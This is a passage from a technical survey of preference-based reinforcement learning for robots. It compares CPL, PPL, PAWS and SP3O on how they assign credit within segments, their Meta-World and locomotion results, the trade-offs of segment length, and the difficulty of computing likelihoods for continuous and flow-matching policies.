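The CPL loss is log(1 + e^(−D)), where D = S(σ⁺) − S(σ⁻). The general version also discounts later steps, but the experiments used no discount. Training is ordinary supervised learning on recorded segments. In the Meta-World experiments, the policy gives a normal distribution of fixed width over actions, so log π is in effect the negative squared distance between the policy's average action and the recorded one. The loss is therefore lower when the policy's average actions are closer to the actions in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one.

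Adding a reference policy changes each score to α log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)], which makes the loss identical to a DPO loss summed over a segment. The judge's answers now fit this loss because the judge goes by regret. In the earlier example with two different starting states, segment A had the higher return but gave up 2 points, and segment B gave up none. The judge therefore prefers B with probability 0.88, as the loss predicts for the best policy. The value terms that DPO left out no longer matter because the judge has already accounted for them.

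Ordinary DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. With nothing after the action, its advantage is

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) − V*(s)

The value V*(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels and leaves only the difference between their rewards. A developer who compares single replies to one prompt therefore doesn't need to know whether judges compare them by return or by regret.

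### What the guarantee covers

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited answers if judges follow the regret model exactly, including the logistic shape of its errors. The proof also shows how credit reaches individual steps. With complete data, the trained policy must predict the right probability for every pair of segments. For segments that are identical up to their last action, summing the exponentials of their scores over all possible last actions removes the last step, because its probabilities sum to 1 under both the trained policy and the optimal one. The two policies must therefore also agree on segments one step shorter. Repeating this removes one step at a time until only single actions are left.

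In effect, complete data include a comparison of a central grip with an off-centre one, with everything else the same. A finite recording of continuous actions contains almost no such comparisons.

A second result is that, with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward, because one can choose r(s, a) = α log π(a | s). This prevents CPL from learning an arbitrary constant bonus for every step. A reward model can learn such a bonus, because comparisons of equally long segments cannot rule it out. However, the reward for which CPL's policy is optimal need not be the one the judge had in mind.

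As in the earlier example with three actions, many policies can have the same loss on a finite dataset, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. CPL chooses among them by multiplying the score of the rejected segment by a constant λ between 0 and 1:

D = S(σ⁺) − λS(σ⁻)

Suppose one policy gives the two segments scores of −1 and −3, and another gives them −11 and −13. The scores differ by 2 under both policies, so the plain loss is 0.13 for each. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, D becomes 0.5 for the first policy and −4.5 for the second, and the losses become 0.47 and 4.51. The first policy now has the lower loss because it makes the recorded actions more probable.

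This keeps the policy close to its data but doesn't separate the grip from the wobble, since both are in the preferred segment. In principle, regret could locate a mistake, since a bad action has a large negative advantage while good actions have advantages near the maximum. But the judge reveals only which segment has the better total, so the loss still pushes every action in a segment equally.

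### Results with computed labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by a partly trained policy, with noise added to its actions, and cut out 64-step segments. They determined which segment in each pair had the lower regret using value estimates from an oracle policy, which was trained until it always succeeded. The sparse dataset contains 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs, so each segment appears once, while the dense dataset compares each of 2,500 segments with all the others.

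The table shows success rates in percent. CPL's scores are those that Cho and colleagues list from the original experiments.

| Task | Recorded attempts | CPL, dense | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 24.5 | 29.8 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer open | 60.1 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 70.4 | 81.2 |

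CPL improved on the recorded attempts in every task. With sparse comparisons, it also beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. The earlier methods included imitating the preferred segments and a two-stage method that learned a reward for each step and then trained a policy with IQL.

The two-stage method became more competitive when the policies had to work from 64-by-64-pixel images. With dense comparisons, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one, but the two methods were about equal with sparse comparisons. CPL trained in 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 for the two-stage method, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

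With 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except plate slide as the number of comparisons per segment grew. The extra comparisons make each segment's total more precise but provide little information about the steps inside it. The dense dataset has about 3.1 million comparisons, but all of them are differences between the same 2,500 totals, so at most 2,499 are independent, while the segments contain 160,000 steps.

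The oracle's labels fit CPL's assumption by design, so the experiments test how well the method works if judges go by regret, not whether people do. The labels didn't put the two-stage method at an obvious disadvantage, though. It learns an approximation of the optimal advantage from such labels and uses it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues show that a perfect version of this reward would have the same best policy as the true reward, and would be so heavily shaped that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action.

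Even with an oracle, regret was hard to measure because several ways of estimating it that should agree in theory gave different answers in practice. The team chose the formula that uses the segment's return and the values at its two ends, because it usually agreed best with the others.

### Results with human labels

The human labels came from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets that Kim and colleagues used for Preference Transformer, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset. The expert datasets include recordings of a skilled policy, while the replay datasets come from a policy that was still learning. Because there were so few answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used its predictions to create dense comparisons for CPL.

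| Dataset | Two-stage method with IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one dataset and the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker2d replay labels may not reflect regret, because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance. That is possible, but it would also mean CPL depends heavily on how a particular person judges. Locomotion scores are in any case weak evidence about credit assignment.

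The later paper *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* builds on CPL for fixed datasets with rare rewards. In this setting, value estimates can become far too optimistic about situations the data barely cover.

### When different policies produced the data

CPL scores an action as if the arm will act optimally afterwards. Cho and colleagues object that recorded segments usually come from policies that are far from optimal. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), takes into account the *behaviour policy* b, which is the policy that produced the segment. It redefines regret as

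regret = V*(s) − Q_b(s, a)

where Q_b is the return expected if b continues after the action.

Suppose two recordings show a skilled operator and a beginner both gripping the peg centrally. The skilled operator usually goes on to insert it, and the beginner usually jams it. A judge who considers what each operator is likely to do next will rate the same grip differently in the two recordings. If the recordings don't identify the operator, the learner treats the grip's different results as chance in the environment, when they actually come from a difference between the two policies. Cho and colleagues call this *likelihood mismatch*.

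The two definitions of regret differ by Q*(s, a) − Q_b(s, a), which is what the behaviour policy loses by acting imperfectly later on. Cho and colleagues prove that this loss equals αK, where K adds up the expected KL divergences between b and the optimal policy over all later steps, with discounting. This gives

−regret = α[log π*(a | s) − K]

CPL uses only the first term. PPL uses both and replaces π* with the policy being trained. PPL therefore moves the policy towards the recorded action and the behaviour policy's later choices if the segment was preferred, and away from them if it was rejected.

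Computing K exactly would require new rollouts from every recorded state. PPL instead uses the next L steps of the same segment and averages over them. If L is 0, PPL becomes CPL.

PPL needs *policy labels*, the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. Researchers have these when they record data with their own policies, but human operators can't supply them. When labels are missing, Cho and colleagues assume that each segment came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. Under this assumption, the correction only changes how much each step counts. Summing the terms gives a weight that rises from 1 at the first step to 2 at step L + 1 and stays there. A late mistake therefore counts up to twice as much as an early one, whether or not it mattered more.

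PPL and CPL performed about equally on the original CPL datasets. With dense comparisons, PPL averaged 65% success and a rerun of CPL averaged 64%. With sparse comparisons, the averages were 63% and 62%. Cho and colleagues then recorded new datasets for the same six tasks. Some contained attempts by a single policy per task that succeeded about half the time, while the mixed datasets also included attempts by a policy with a 20% success rate. The table shows average success in percent.

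| Data | Imitation of preferred segments | Two-stage method with IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One policy, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL beat CPL on all six tasks with mixed data, but its lead over the two-stage method was less consistent. The two-stage method did better at opening a door and sweeping an object. PPL's lead with sparse mixed data comes largely from bin picking, where it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the two-stage method. On the other five tasks, PPL averaged 63% and the two-stage method averaged 60%.

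Likelihood mismatch explains only part of the gap between PPL and CPL. CPL trailed PPL by 17 to 21 points even when a single policy had produced the data, so differences between policies could not have been mistaken for chance. Adding data from the weaker policy widened the gap to between 23 and 26 points.

Cho and colleagues also kept the steps that followed a success in their new datasets, whereas Hejna and colleagues had removed them from the originals. The new labels may be noisier too, because the oracle had not trained on the recorded attempts. Both teams labelled segments by the same basic procedure, which uses the values of a near-optimal policy. This simulated judge matches CPL's definition of regret more closely than PPL's, so PPL is unlikely to have succeeded by modelling the judge better.

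A comparison within PPL supports the policy labels more directly. Replacing them with the deterministic substitute reduced performance slightly when one policy produced the data, but considerably more with mixed data. The labels are easy to get when a robot learns from its own attempts. In that setting, PPL did about as well as PEBBLE on five tasks with about 9% as many parameters, although the results depended heavily on which segments the program selected for comparison.

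### What the judge has to know

In a two-stage method, the judge evaluates what happened in a clip, and reinforcement learning estimates what would happen next. CPL requires the judge to make that estimate. If a clip ends halfway through the carry, the judge has to know whether a capable arm could still insert a peg held off-centre. PPL's definition of regret instead requires the judge to predict how well the policy that produced the clip would continue. If judges compare clips by return rather than regret, CPL makes the same errors as a DPO loss on segments.

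Whoever labels the preferences must also discount future reward at the rate the loss assumes. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that CPL assumes a known discount, which would be difficult to communicate to a person. Their oracle had been trained on each task until it always succeeded, and it could compute a value for any state. A person watching a video has neither advantage, although an experienced operator may recognise a bad grip long before the peg reaches the hole.

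Longer clips would leave less to forecast, because a clip that runs until the peg goes in or jams shows the result. But they would need more memory during training, since CPL processes whole segments at once, and they would spread each judgment over more actions, making it harder to tell which action deserves the credit.

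## Updating the policy on whole segments

Since judges compare whole segments, an algorithm can update the policy on whole segments too, without dividing the credit among their steps. PAWS and SP3O, both from 2026, do this. PAWS learns from a fixed set of recordings, while SP3O learns from attempts the robot makes during training.

### Scores trained on sums but used on steps

Two-stage methods train a score on segments and then use it on single steps. Taranovic and colleagues, who developed PAWS, argue that this mismatch causes much of the harm that researchers usually blame on missing per-step labels. If so, the same model should give a better training signal when the policy update also uses segment totals.

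Many offline algorithms imitate each recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with its score. In the peg example, all three explanations of the preference in the table give the two attempts totals of 3 and 1. If the grip gets the credit, the central grip has a weight of e³, or about 20, and the wobble has a weight of 1. If the carry gets the credit, these weights swap, and the policy learns mainly to wobble. With whole-segment weights, every action in the preferred attempt gets about 20 and every action in the rejected one gets e¹, or about 2.7, whichever explanation the model has learned. But the wobble then always gets as much weight as the central grip.

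Taranovic and colleagues call the mismatch a distribution shift, which usually means that a model receives different inputs in use than in training. The term fits a transformer that processes a whole segment at once. It is less accurate for a network that scores each state and action separately, because its inputs are the same in training and in use. For such a network, the problem is that preferences constrain segment totals more tightly than individual scores.

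Adding up scores over a segment also makes their errors smaller relative to the gap between operators. Suppose a skilled operator's actions should score 0.1 higher per step than a beginner's, and each learned score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On a single step, the gap is a tenth of the typical error. Over 64 steps, the gap grows to 6.4 while the typical error grows to 8, so the ratio rises to 0.8. This helps only if the skilled operator is better throughout the segment.

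Jia and colleagues proved that, with enough data and good coverage, the mismatch can be harmless in theory. Their proof relies on states that many recorded trajectories pass through. What happens after the arm reaches such a state doesn't depend on how it got there, so reward errors before the state cannot reliably cancel errors after it. If the model predicts totals accurately, the error accumulated on the way to state s, written c(s), must therefore be nearly the same for every route. The error on a step from s to s′ is then roughly c(s′) − c(s), which has the form of undiscounted potential shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged.

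This argument depends on a network treating nearby states alike, because the same state almost never recurs in continuous control. The guarantee for preferences also contains the factor exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is about 55 for V = 2 and 22,000 for V = 5. With a few hundred comparisons, the theorem gives little reason to trust individual scores.

### How PAWS trains a policy

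PAWS first trains an advantage model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on summed scores. Like CPL, it assumes that judges compare advantages instead of returns. Write A(σ) for the summed advantage of segment σ. The next step is to find a new distribution p over segments:

maximise the average A(σ) under p, with KL(p ‖ p_data) ≤ ε

Here p_data is the distribution of the recorded segments, and ε limits how far p can move from it. The solution is

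p*(σ) ∝ p_data(σ) · exp(A(σ)/λ)

where λ is a constant that depends on ε. This has the same exponential form as the best policy in the DPO derivation, but it reweights whole segments instead of single actions.

PAWS then fits the policy to p*. The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on the policy, which leaves a weighted form of imitation:

maximise the sum over segments of exp(A(σ)/λ) · [log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(aₖ | sₖ)]

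This update requires no new attempts or value estimates. The weights in PAWS are all positive, so a bad segment has almost no effect on the policy, whereas CPL lowers the probability of that segment's actions.

Adding the same arbitrary bonus to every step does no harm, because it multiplies the weights of all equally long segments by the same factor. But the loss doesn't fully determine segment totals either. If each segment appears in only one comparison, adding 5 to both totals in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, but at λ = 1 it multiplies both weights by about 148. A segment's weight relative to segments from other pairs therefore still depends on how the network generalises.

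The constant λ controls how selective the imitation is. Taranovic and colleagues set it through the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of segment i. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of segments, and if one weight dominates, n_eff is close to 1. For two segments with totals of 3 and 1, n_eff is 1.27 at λ = 1 and 1.89 at λ = 4. The user picks a target, such as 10% of the data, and a search finds the matching λ. This is easier than choosing ε directly, since a suitable ε depends on the number of action dimensions and the size of the dataset.

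The best target also depends on the amount of data. On three Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons, a 10% target worked best among targets from 5% to 50%. With 50 comparisons, a much larger target worked better. The main Meta-World tests nevertheless used 10% throughout, so with 50 comparisons, segments from only about five were left.

### Results in manipulation and locomotion

The main tests used ten Meta-World tasks with 64-step segments and labels computed by a program. The table shows average success rates in percent. One version of PAWS uses a transformer to score the steps, and the other uses a simple network.

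| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preference weights | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Two-stage method with IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

Each result averages ten runs and uses the best smoothed score during training, which inflates every method's score. With 500 comparisons, PAWS led by almost 5 points, although CPL was better at pressing a button and opening a drawer. With 50 comparisons, PAWS's average lead over Preference Transformer was at most 1.5 points. On peg insertion, PAWS succeeded 23 to 24% of the time, compared with 33% for plain imitation. The selective 10% target may partly explain this.

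The four locomotion tasks were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with attempts of 250 steps that could not end early. The better version of PAWS had the highest average return on every task with both 50 and 500 comparisons. Its lead was sometimes clear. On HalfCheetah with 500 comparisons, PAWS earned 1,483 and the next best method earned 1,118. On Hopper with 50 comparisons, PAWS earned 512 and the next best method earned 500, a difference well within the margin of error.

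Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two Meta-World tasks, watching two videos side by side and having to choose one. Each training run used one person's answers, so the results include differences between people. On the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with the simple network and 82% with the transformer, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 56% for CPL. On the button-pressing task, PAWS succeeded 56 to 57% of the time, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer. After a strict correction for multiple tests, PAWS with the simple network was significantly better at opening the door than every method except Preference Transformer.

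### Testing the mismatch directly

These comparisons change several things at once. A more direct test kept the same kind of advantage model and weighted imitation, but weighted each action by its own score instead of the segment's total. With 500 preference comparisons, segment weights gave 78% success with either network, while single-step weights gave 67% with the simple network and 63% with the transformer. With 50, segment weights gave 51 to 52% and single-step weights gave 40 to 44%, which is worse than plain imitation. The difference was especially large on peg insertion, where the transformer with 500 preference comparisons reached 81% using segment weights and 55% using single-step weights.

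This is good evidence that segment weights suit weighted imitation on these data, but not that per-step scores always lower performance by 11 to 15 points. Preference Transformer also passes per-step rewards to the second stage, yet it reached 73.5%. Its second stage estimates values, which may make up for some of the reward errors.

Taranovic and colleagues also varied the segment length. With one-step segments, the two updates are identical. As segments grew longer, single-step updates did much worse, with most of the drop occurring by a length of about 16, while segment updates were much more stable. The experiment also halved the number of comparisons whenever the length doubled, but this affected both updates equally, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them.

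Another test avoids this complication. The team trained the transformer once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update only.

| Steps that share one weight | Success |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

Using eight steps per weight barely improved on the 63% for single steps. The result rose steadily with length, which fits the explanation that averaging over more steps makes each total more reliable. If the main problem were that a transformer receives unfamiliar short inputs, eight steps should have helped more, because they restore some context.

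The team also tested whether the trained policies had learned which actions within a segment were good. For each of 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the steps by the probability the best recorded policy gave each action. They compared this ranking with the trained policy's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. The average correlation was 0.22 for segment updates and 0.05 for single-step updates.

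Giving every step the same weight therefore produced a better order within segments. This can happen because good actions recur in many highly weighted segments, while accidental ones vary. But 0.22 is still a weak correlation, and it is a poor guide to success on a given task. The correlation was 0 for sweeping an object, where PAWS succeeded 74% of the time, and −0.26 for pulling a lever, where it succeeded 58% of the time and beat the other methods. A policy can evidently do well without closely matching the expert's preferences among individual actions.

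### Why the recordings suit PAWS

Each task's recordings came in equal parts from four policies saved at different stages of training. Averaged over the ten tasks, these policies succeeded 6%, 40%, 65% and 95% of the time. Each segment came from a single policy, so its actions tended to be good or bad together. Taranovic and colleagues consider this realistic for robots controlled by operators with different levels of skill.

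The labels also favoured segments recorded by the best policy, because the labelling program preferred the segment whose actions were more probable under that policy. PAWS can therefore do well by distinguishing these segments from the others and imitating them, without identifying which actions mattered. With 500 comparisons, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time, compared with an average of 51% for the recordings and 95% for the best policy.

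The main limit that Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge is that PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, even when the segment mixes good and bad actions. They expect single-step weights to work better if the recordings contain independent noise on each action, as in the datasets that Hejna and colleagues made for CPL, but they did not test such data. In the peg example, PAWS would teach the arm to wobble if most segments with a central grip also contained a wobble. They suggest learning an additional weight for each step, but the method would then again need a source for those weights.

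### SP3O: a policy gradient from segment preferences

SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, does not learn a reward, advantage or value function. Unlike DPO, it allows segments that start in different states and a stochastic environment. In each round, the robot makes new attempts, judges compare segments from them, and the algorithm uses the comparisons to update the policy.

The judge is assumed to score a segment of L steps by its reward plus an estimate of what will follow:

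S(σ) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

The last term, Q̂, is the judge's estimate of the return from the final step onward if the policy in the video continues. It may be off by up to ν. The probability of preferring one segment is again the logistic function of the difference in scores. This model falls between the return and regret models. The judge has to look ahead, as in the regret model, but only has to predict the current policy, which may be easier than predicting an optimal one. PPL's model is similar, but it also subtracts the value an optimal policy could achieve from the starting state.

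SP3O then estimates the size of the difference from repeated judgments of the same pair. If a fraction p of the judgments favour the first segment, the estimated difference is

D = log[p / (1 − p)]

If 44 of 50 judgments favour it, p is 0.88 and D is about 2, with a standard error of about 0.4. The formula gives an infinite D when the vote is unanimous, so it works only for pairs on which judges sometimes disagree.

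The loss multiplies D by the ratio of the segments' probabilities under newer policies to their probabilities under the policy that recorded them, and it limits how much each step's ratio can change the result. These products of ratios cause a separate problem in long segments. At the first update of a round, all the ratios are 1, and gradient ascent weights the log-probability gradient of every action in the first segment by D. SP3O also uses each pair in reverse order, so every action in the other segment gets a weight of −D. Credit within a segment is therefore as uniform as in PAWS.

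Different starting states add noise to these pushes but don't change their average direction. Suppose an arm is in a good position where the policy chooses equally often between two actions, which lead to scores of 8 and 12, and the other segment always scores 4. The two actions then get pushes of 4 and 8. Because their probabilities must add up to 1, only the difference between the pushes matters, so the better action becomes more likely. This depends on how often the current policy chooses each action, which is why SP3O collects new attempts. Assmus and colleagues prove that the average segment gradient is proportional to the gradient of the true objective when the recordings come from the policy being updated and the judge's estimates of the end value are correct.

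Estimating the size of D also helps when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier example, the slow insertion always earns 3 points. Compared with it, the fast insertion has a D of 17 in the 30% of attempts that succeed and −3 in the rest, for an average of 3. SP3O therefore promotes the fast insertion, which is better on average. If the algorithm used only +1 or −1 to record which insertion did better, the average would be −0.4, and it would promote the slow one.

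This works only if judges respond weakly enough to points, because differences as large as 17 would otherwise produce unanimous votes. In most of the simulations, Assmus and colleagues multiplied the differences by 0.1, which would turn 17 and −3 into 1.7 and −0.3. The preference probabilities would then be 85% and 43%, which repeated judgments can estimate.

### Results as attempts get longer

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that also work without a reward model but compare whole attempts rather than segments. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new attempts in each round. P3O uses a pairwise policy gradient much like SP3O's. ZPG makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and uses judgments to find which changes help. All the policies started with random parameters and had 100 updates, with ten attempts per update. SP3O's segments were 5, 20 or 50 steps long,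 and each result is an average over 100 runs.

| Average reward per step as the horizon grows | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rises | rises | flat | falls |
| HalfCheetah | flat | falls | flat | falls |
| Swimmer | rises | falls | falls | falls |

With the longest attempts, at least one of the three segment lengths beat all the other methods on each robot, but this doesn't show that one length works best everywhere. The team left out simulated robots whose attempts often end early, such as those that can fall over.

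A smaller experiment with a 6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern. It trained the model to write less toxic text, treating each sentence as a segment. At 64 tokens per reply, SP3O performed about as well as P3O and better than Online DPO. At 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than the other two, which slowed down.

In the robot tests, SP3O was judged on the same number of steps as Online DPO and P3O but received far more judgments. With 1,000-step attempts, Online DPO and P3O compared 45 pairs per update, or 90,000 steps. Divided into 20-step segments, those steps make 2,250 pairs. The simulation used 50 judgments per pair, so SP3O received 112,500 judgments per update and more than 11 million over the whole run. People would need over 9,000 hours to make that many at three seconds each, the fast end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for short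 clips. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive queries throughout training and suggest replacing people with rules, AI judges or a learned preference model. A learned model would save human effort but could bring back problems like those of a reward model.

The simulated judge also used information that a person watching a clip would lack. It based the value at the end of a segment on the rewards that actually followed in the same attempt. If a clip ended halfway through the carry and the peg later jammed, that value would already reflect the jam. The experiments therefore test the gradient estimator, but not whether people can make the forecasts it requires.

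### Segments that are too short or too long

Assmus and colleagues derive a bound that shows how segment length affects the error in estimating a policy's value. If a judge can view N steps per update, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

As the segment length L increases, the first term grows because the same N steps contain fewer independent samples, and the second term shrinks because discounting reduces the effect of a wrong estimate at the end of the segment.

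Take γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible value is 10, and the judge's estimate of the end value can be wrong by half of that. The bound becomes

10 · √(3.69 · L / N) + 5 · 0.9^(L−1)

| Segment length L | Bound for N = 10,000 | Bound for N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.19 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 34 | **1.27** | 0.51 |
| 46 | 1.35 | **0.46** |
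| 64 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.61 |

The best segment length is about 34 steps for the smaller budget and about 46 for the larger one. Ten times as much viewing hardly helps with single steps, because almost all the error comes from the judge's estimate of the end value. That error is small for longer segments, so more data can reduce the rest. The best length therefore increases with the budget, but only slightly, because each additional step cuts the end-value error by 10%.

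These lengths depend heavily on the discount. At γ = 0.99, with the judge again wrong by up to half the largest possible value, the best length for 100,000 steps would be about 340, much longer than the segments judges usually see. In simulations with HalfCheetah, Assmus and colleagues tested lengths from 5 to 40 with six budgets, averaging the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts, so the bound is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than for choosing a length.

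It also leaves out how people judge segments and how credit spreads within them. Very short segments give the viewer too little context. This may be why longer segments improved the results in *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from preferences about several objectives at once, although shorter ones still worked. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that its methods were fairly insensitive to segment length, although longer segments were expected to help. One possible explanation is that walking and running repeat the same movements, so a short segment shows most of what matters. That would not apply to a peg task, where the grip happens once.

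Longer segments have other drawbacks. They can make yes-or-no answers less informative, as Du and colleagues showed for ratings of single segments. They are also more likely to mix good and bad actions, and PAWS and SP3O assign the same credit to both. Du and colleagues suggest that people can judge driving more easily in units such as passing through an intersection or parking. A comparable unit in the peg task would run from the grip until the peg meets the rim, which takes about a hundred steps. A 64-step segment therefore cannot include both events, and a segment long enough to include both also contains the whole carry.

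## Likelihoods of long continuous action sequences

DPO, CPL and SP3O all train on the probabilities that a policy gives to the actions in a segment. A language model outputs a probability for every possible token. With continuous actions, the probability of any exact action is zero, so a robot policy has a probability density instead, and many large robot policies need a lot of computation to evaluate it. These difficulties come from the actions and would exist even in a single-step task, but long segments make several of them much worse.

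### Densities have no upper limit

A density is a probability per unit of action. If a gripper's position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the density at the centre is about 0.4 per centimetre, or 0.04 per millimetre. With a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, it is about 4 per centimetre. A token's log-probability is never above 0, but a log-density depends on the units, and its value at the centre grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks.

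For a Gaussian policy with the same standard deviation σ in each of d independent dimensions,

log π(a | s) = −½(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) − d · log(σ√(2π))

where each z is the distance from the policy's mean in standard deviations.

An arm with seven action dimensions produces 448 numbers in a 64-step segment. Halving σ adds 0.69 to the second term for each number, or 311 for the segment. Such constants cancel when a loss subtracts the scores of two equally long segments and σ is the same in every state, unless the loss multiplies the rejected segment's score by a factor λ below 1, as Hejna and colleagues do in CPL. With λ at 0.5, measuring actions in millimetres instead of centimetres would shift D by 516 times the constant α, although the arm moves as before. A score based only on squared distance avoids this, and their fixed-width policies in effect use such a score.

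The squared distances also affect credit. A preference loss weights the log-density of every action in a segment equally, but each action's pull on the policy's mean is proportional to z, its distance from that mean in standard deviations. An action two standard deviations away pulls four times as hard as one half a standard deviation away. In the preferred peg attempt, an unusual wobble can therefore change the policy more than a grip close to the policy's mean.

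### Saturation over 64 steps

Suppose every action in the preferred segment lies one standard deviation from the reference policy's mean in all seven dimensions, and training moves the mean onto those actions. The segment has 64 steps and therefore 448 action values. Each value's log-density rises by 0.5, so the segment's log-density rises by 224. If the rejected segment's log-density stays the same and the DPO constant β is 0.1, D is 22.4. The factor 1 − P, which scales the gradient for every step, is then about 2 in 10 billion, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. With one step instead of 64, the same shift gives a D of 0.35, and 1 − P is still 0.41.

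The push weakens long before the mean reaches the preferred actions. Moving the mean by about 5% of a standard deviation in every dimension at every step brings D to 2 and cuts 1 − P from 0.5 to 0.12. A move of a full standard deviation at a single step, such as the grip, adds only 0.35 to D. Training can therefore fit the preference through tiny changes throughout the segment, including the wobble, while hardly changing the grip.

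If the policy favours the rejected segment by the same 224, D is −22.4 and the push is at full strength. With differences this large, the logistic function works almost like a switch between pairs the policy ranks correctly and pairs it doesn't.

Dividing β by the number of steps brings D back to 0.35. But β also controls the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A difference of 2 points in return corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 20 when β is 0.1 and 1,280 when β is 0.1/64, so the smaller β permits much larger changes to the policy.

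### Products of ratios

Some algorithms use the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so small differences at each step multiply over a segment. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, a 50-step segment is about 117 times as likely under the new policy as under the one that recorded it. At 0.9 per step, the product is 0.005. Taking the logarithm turns 117 into 4.8, so DPO, which uses the logarithm, suffers from saturation but not from exponential growth.

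An algorithm can reuse old recorded segments by weighting each one by the ratio of its likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one. The weights average 1, but their variance can be very large. Suppose the means of two Gaussian policies differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of seven dimensions. The average squared weight is e^0.07 for one step and, if the steps are independent, e^4.48 for 64 steps. The standard deviation of the weight rises from 0.27 to 9.3, and 1,000 recorded segments are about as informative as 11 segments from the new policy.

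Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that under mild assumptions the variance of an estimate weighted by the full product of likelihood ratios grows exponentially with the horizon. In some cases, two alternatives reduce this to growth with the square of the horizon. One weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and the other by how often each policy reaches the state and action. Both can also increase the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with the full product and 0.27 and 0.32 with the alternatives. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) also gives examples of exponential variance in very simple finite tasks.

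With preferences, the first alternative is available only if a model has already divided the judgment into rewards for each step. SP3O's limits on the ratios reduce the variance but add some bias.

### Policies without a cheap likelihood

A flow-matching policy starts from random noise ε and moves it in small steps to an *action chunk*, a block of consecutive actions that the robot then carries out. A network v predicts the direction and speed of each move. Like many large robot policies, a flow-matching policy doesn't output a mean and a standard deviation. It can represent several separate good ways to grip an object, which a single bell curve can't.

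The density of a finished chunk depends on how much the moves stretched or squeezed the space around it. Computing it exactly requires the derivative of each output of v with respect to the matching input. For a chunk of ten actions with seven numbers each, that means up to 70 derivative calculations at each of perhaps ten moves, for both the policy and the reference. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) calls this computationally prohibitive for reinforcement learning. Diffusion policies add fresh noise while generating an action, so many random paths can lead to the same action, and its exact density is an integral over all of them.

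Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024 for image generators, avoids the likelihood calculation by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished images. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound on the loss that needs only one denoising step at a time. Each step is a Gaussian with a known width, so its log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared prediction errors. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the method as replacing the log-ratio with a "denoising-loss improvement".

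The version for flow matching mixes a recorded chunk a with noise, x = (1 − t)ε + ta, and tests whether the network can predict the direction from the noise to the chunk:

ℓ(a) = average over t and ε of ‖v(x, t, s) − (a − ε)‖²

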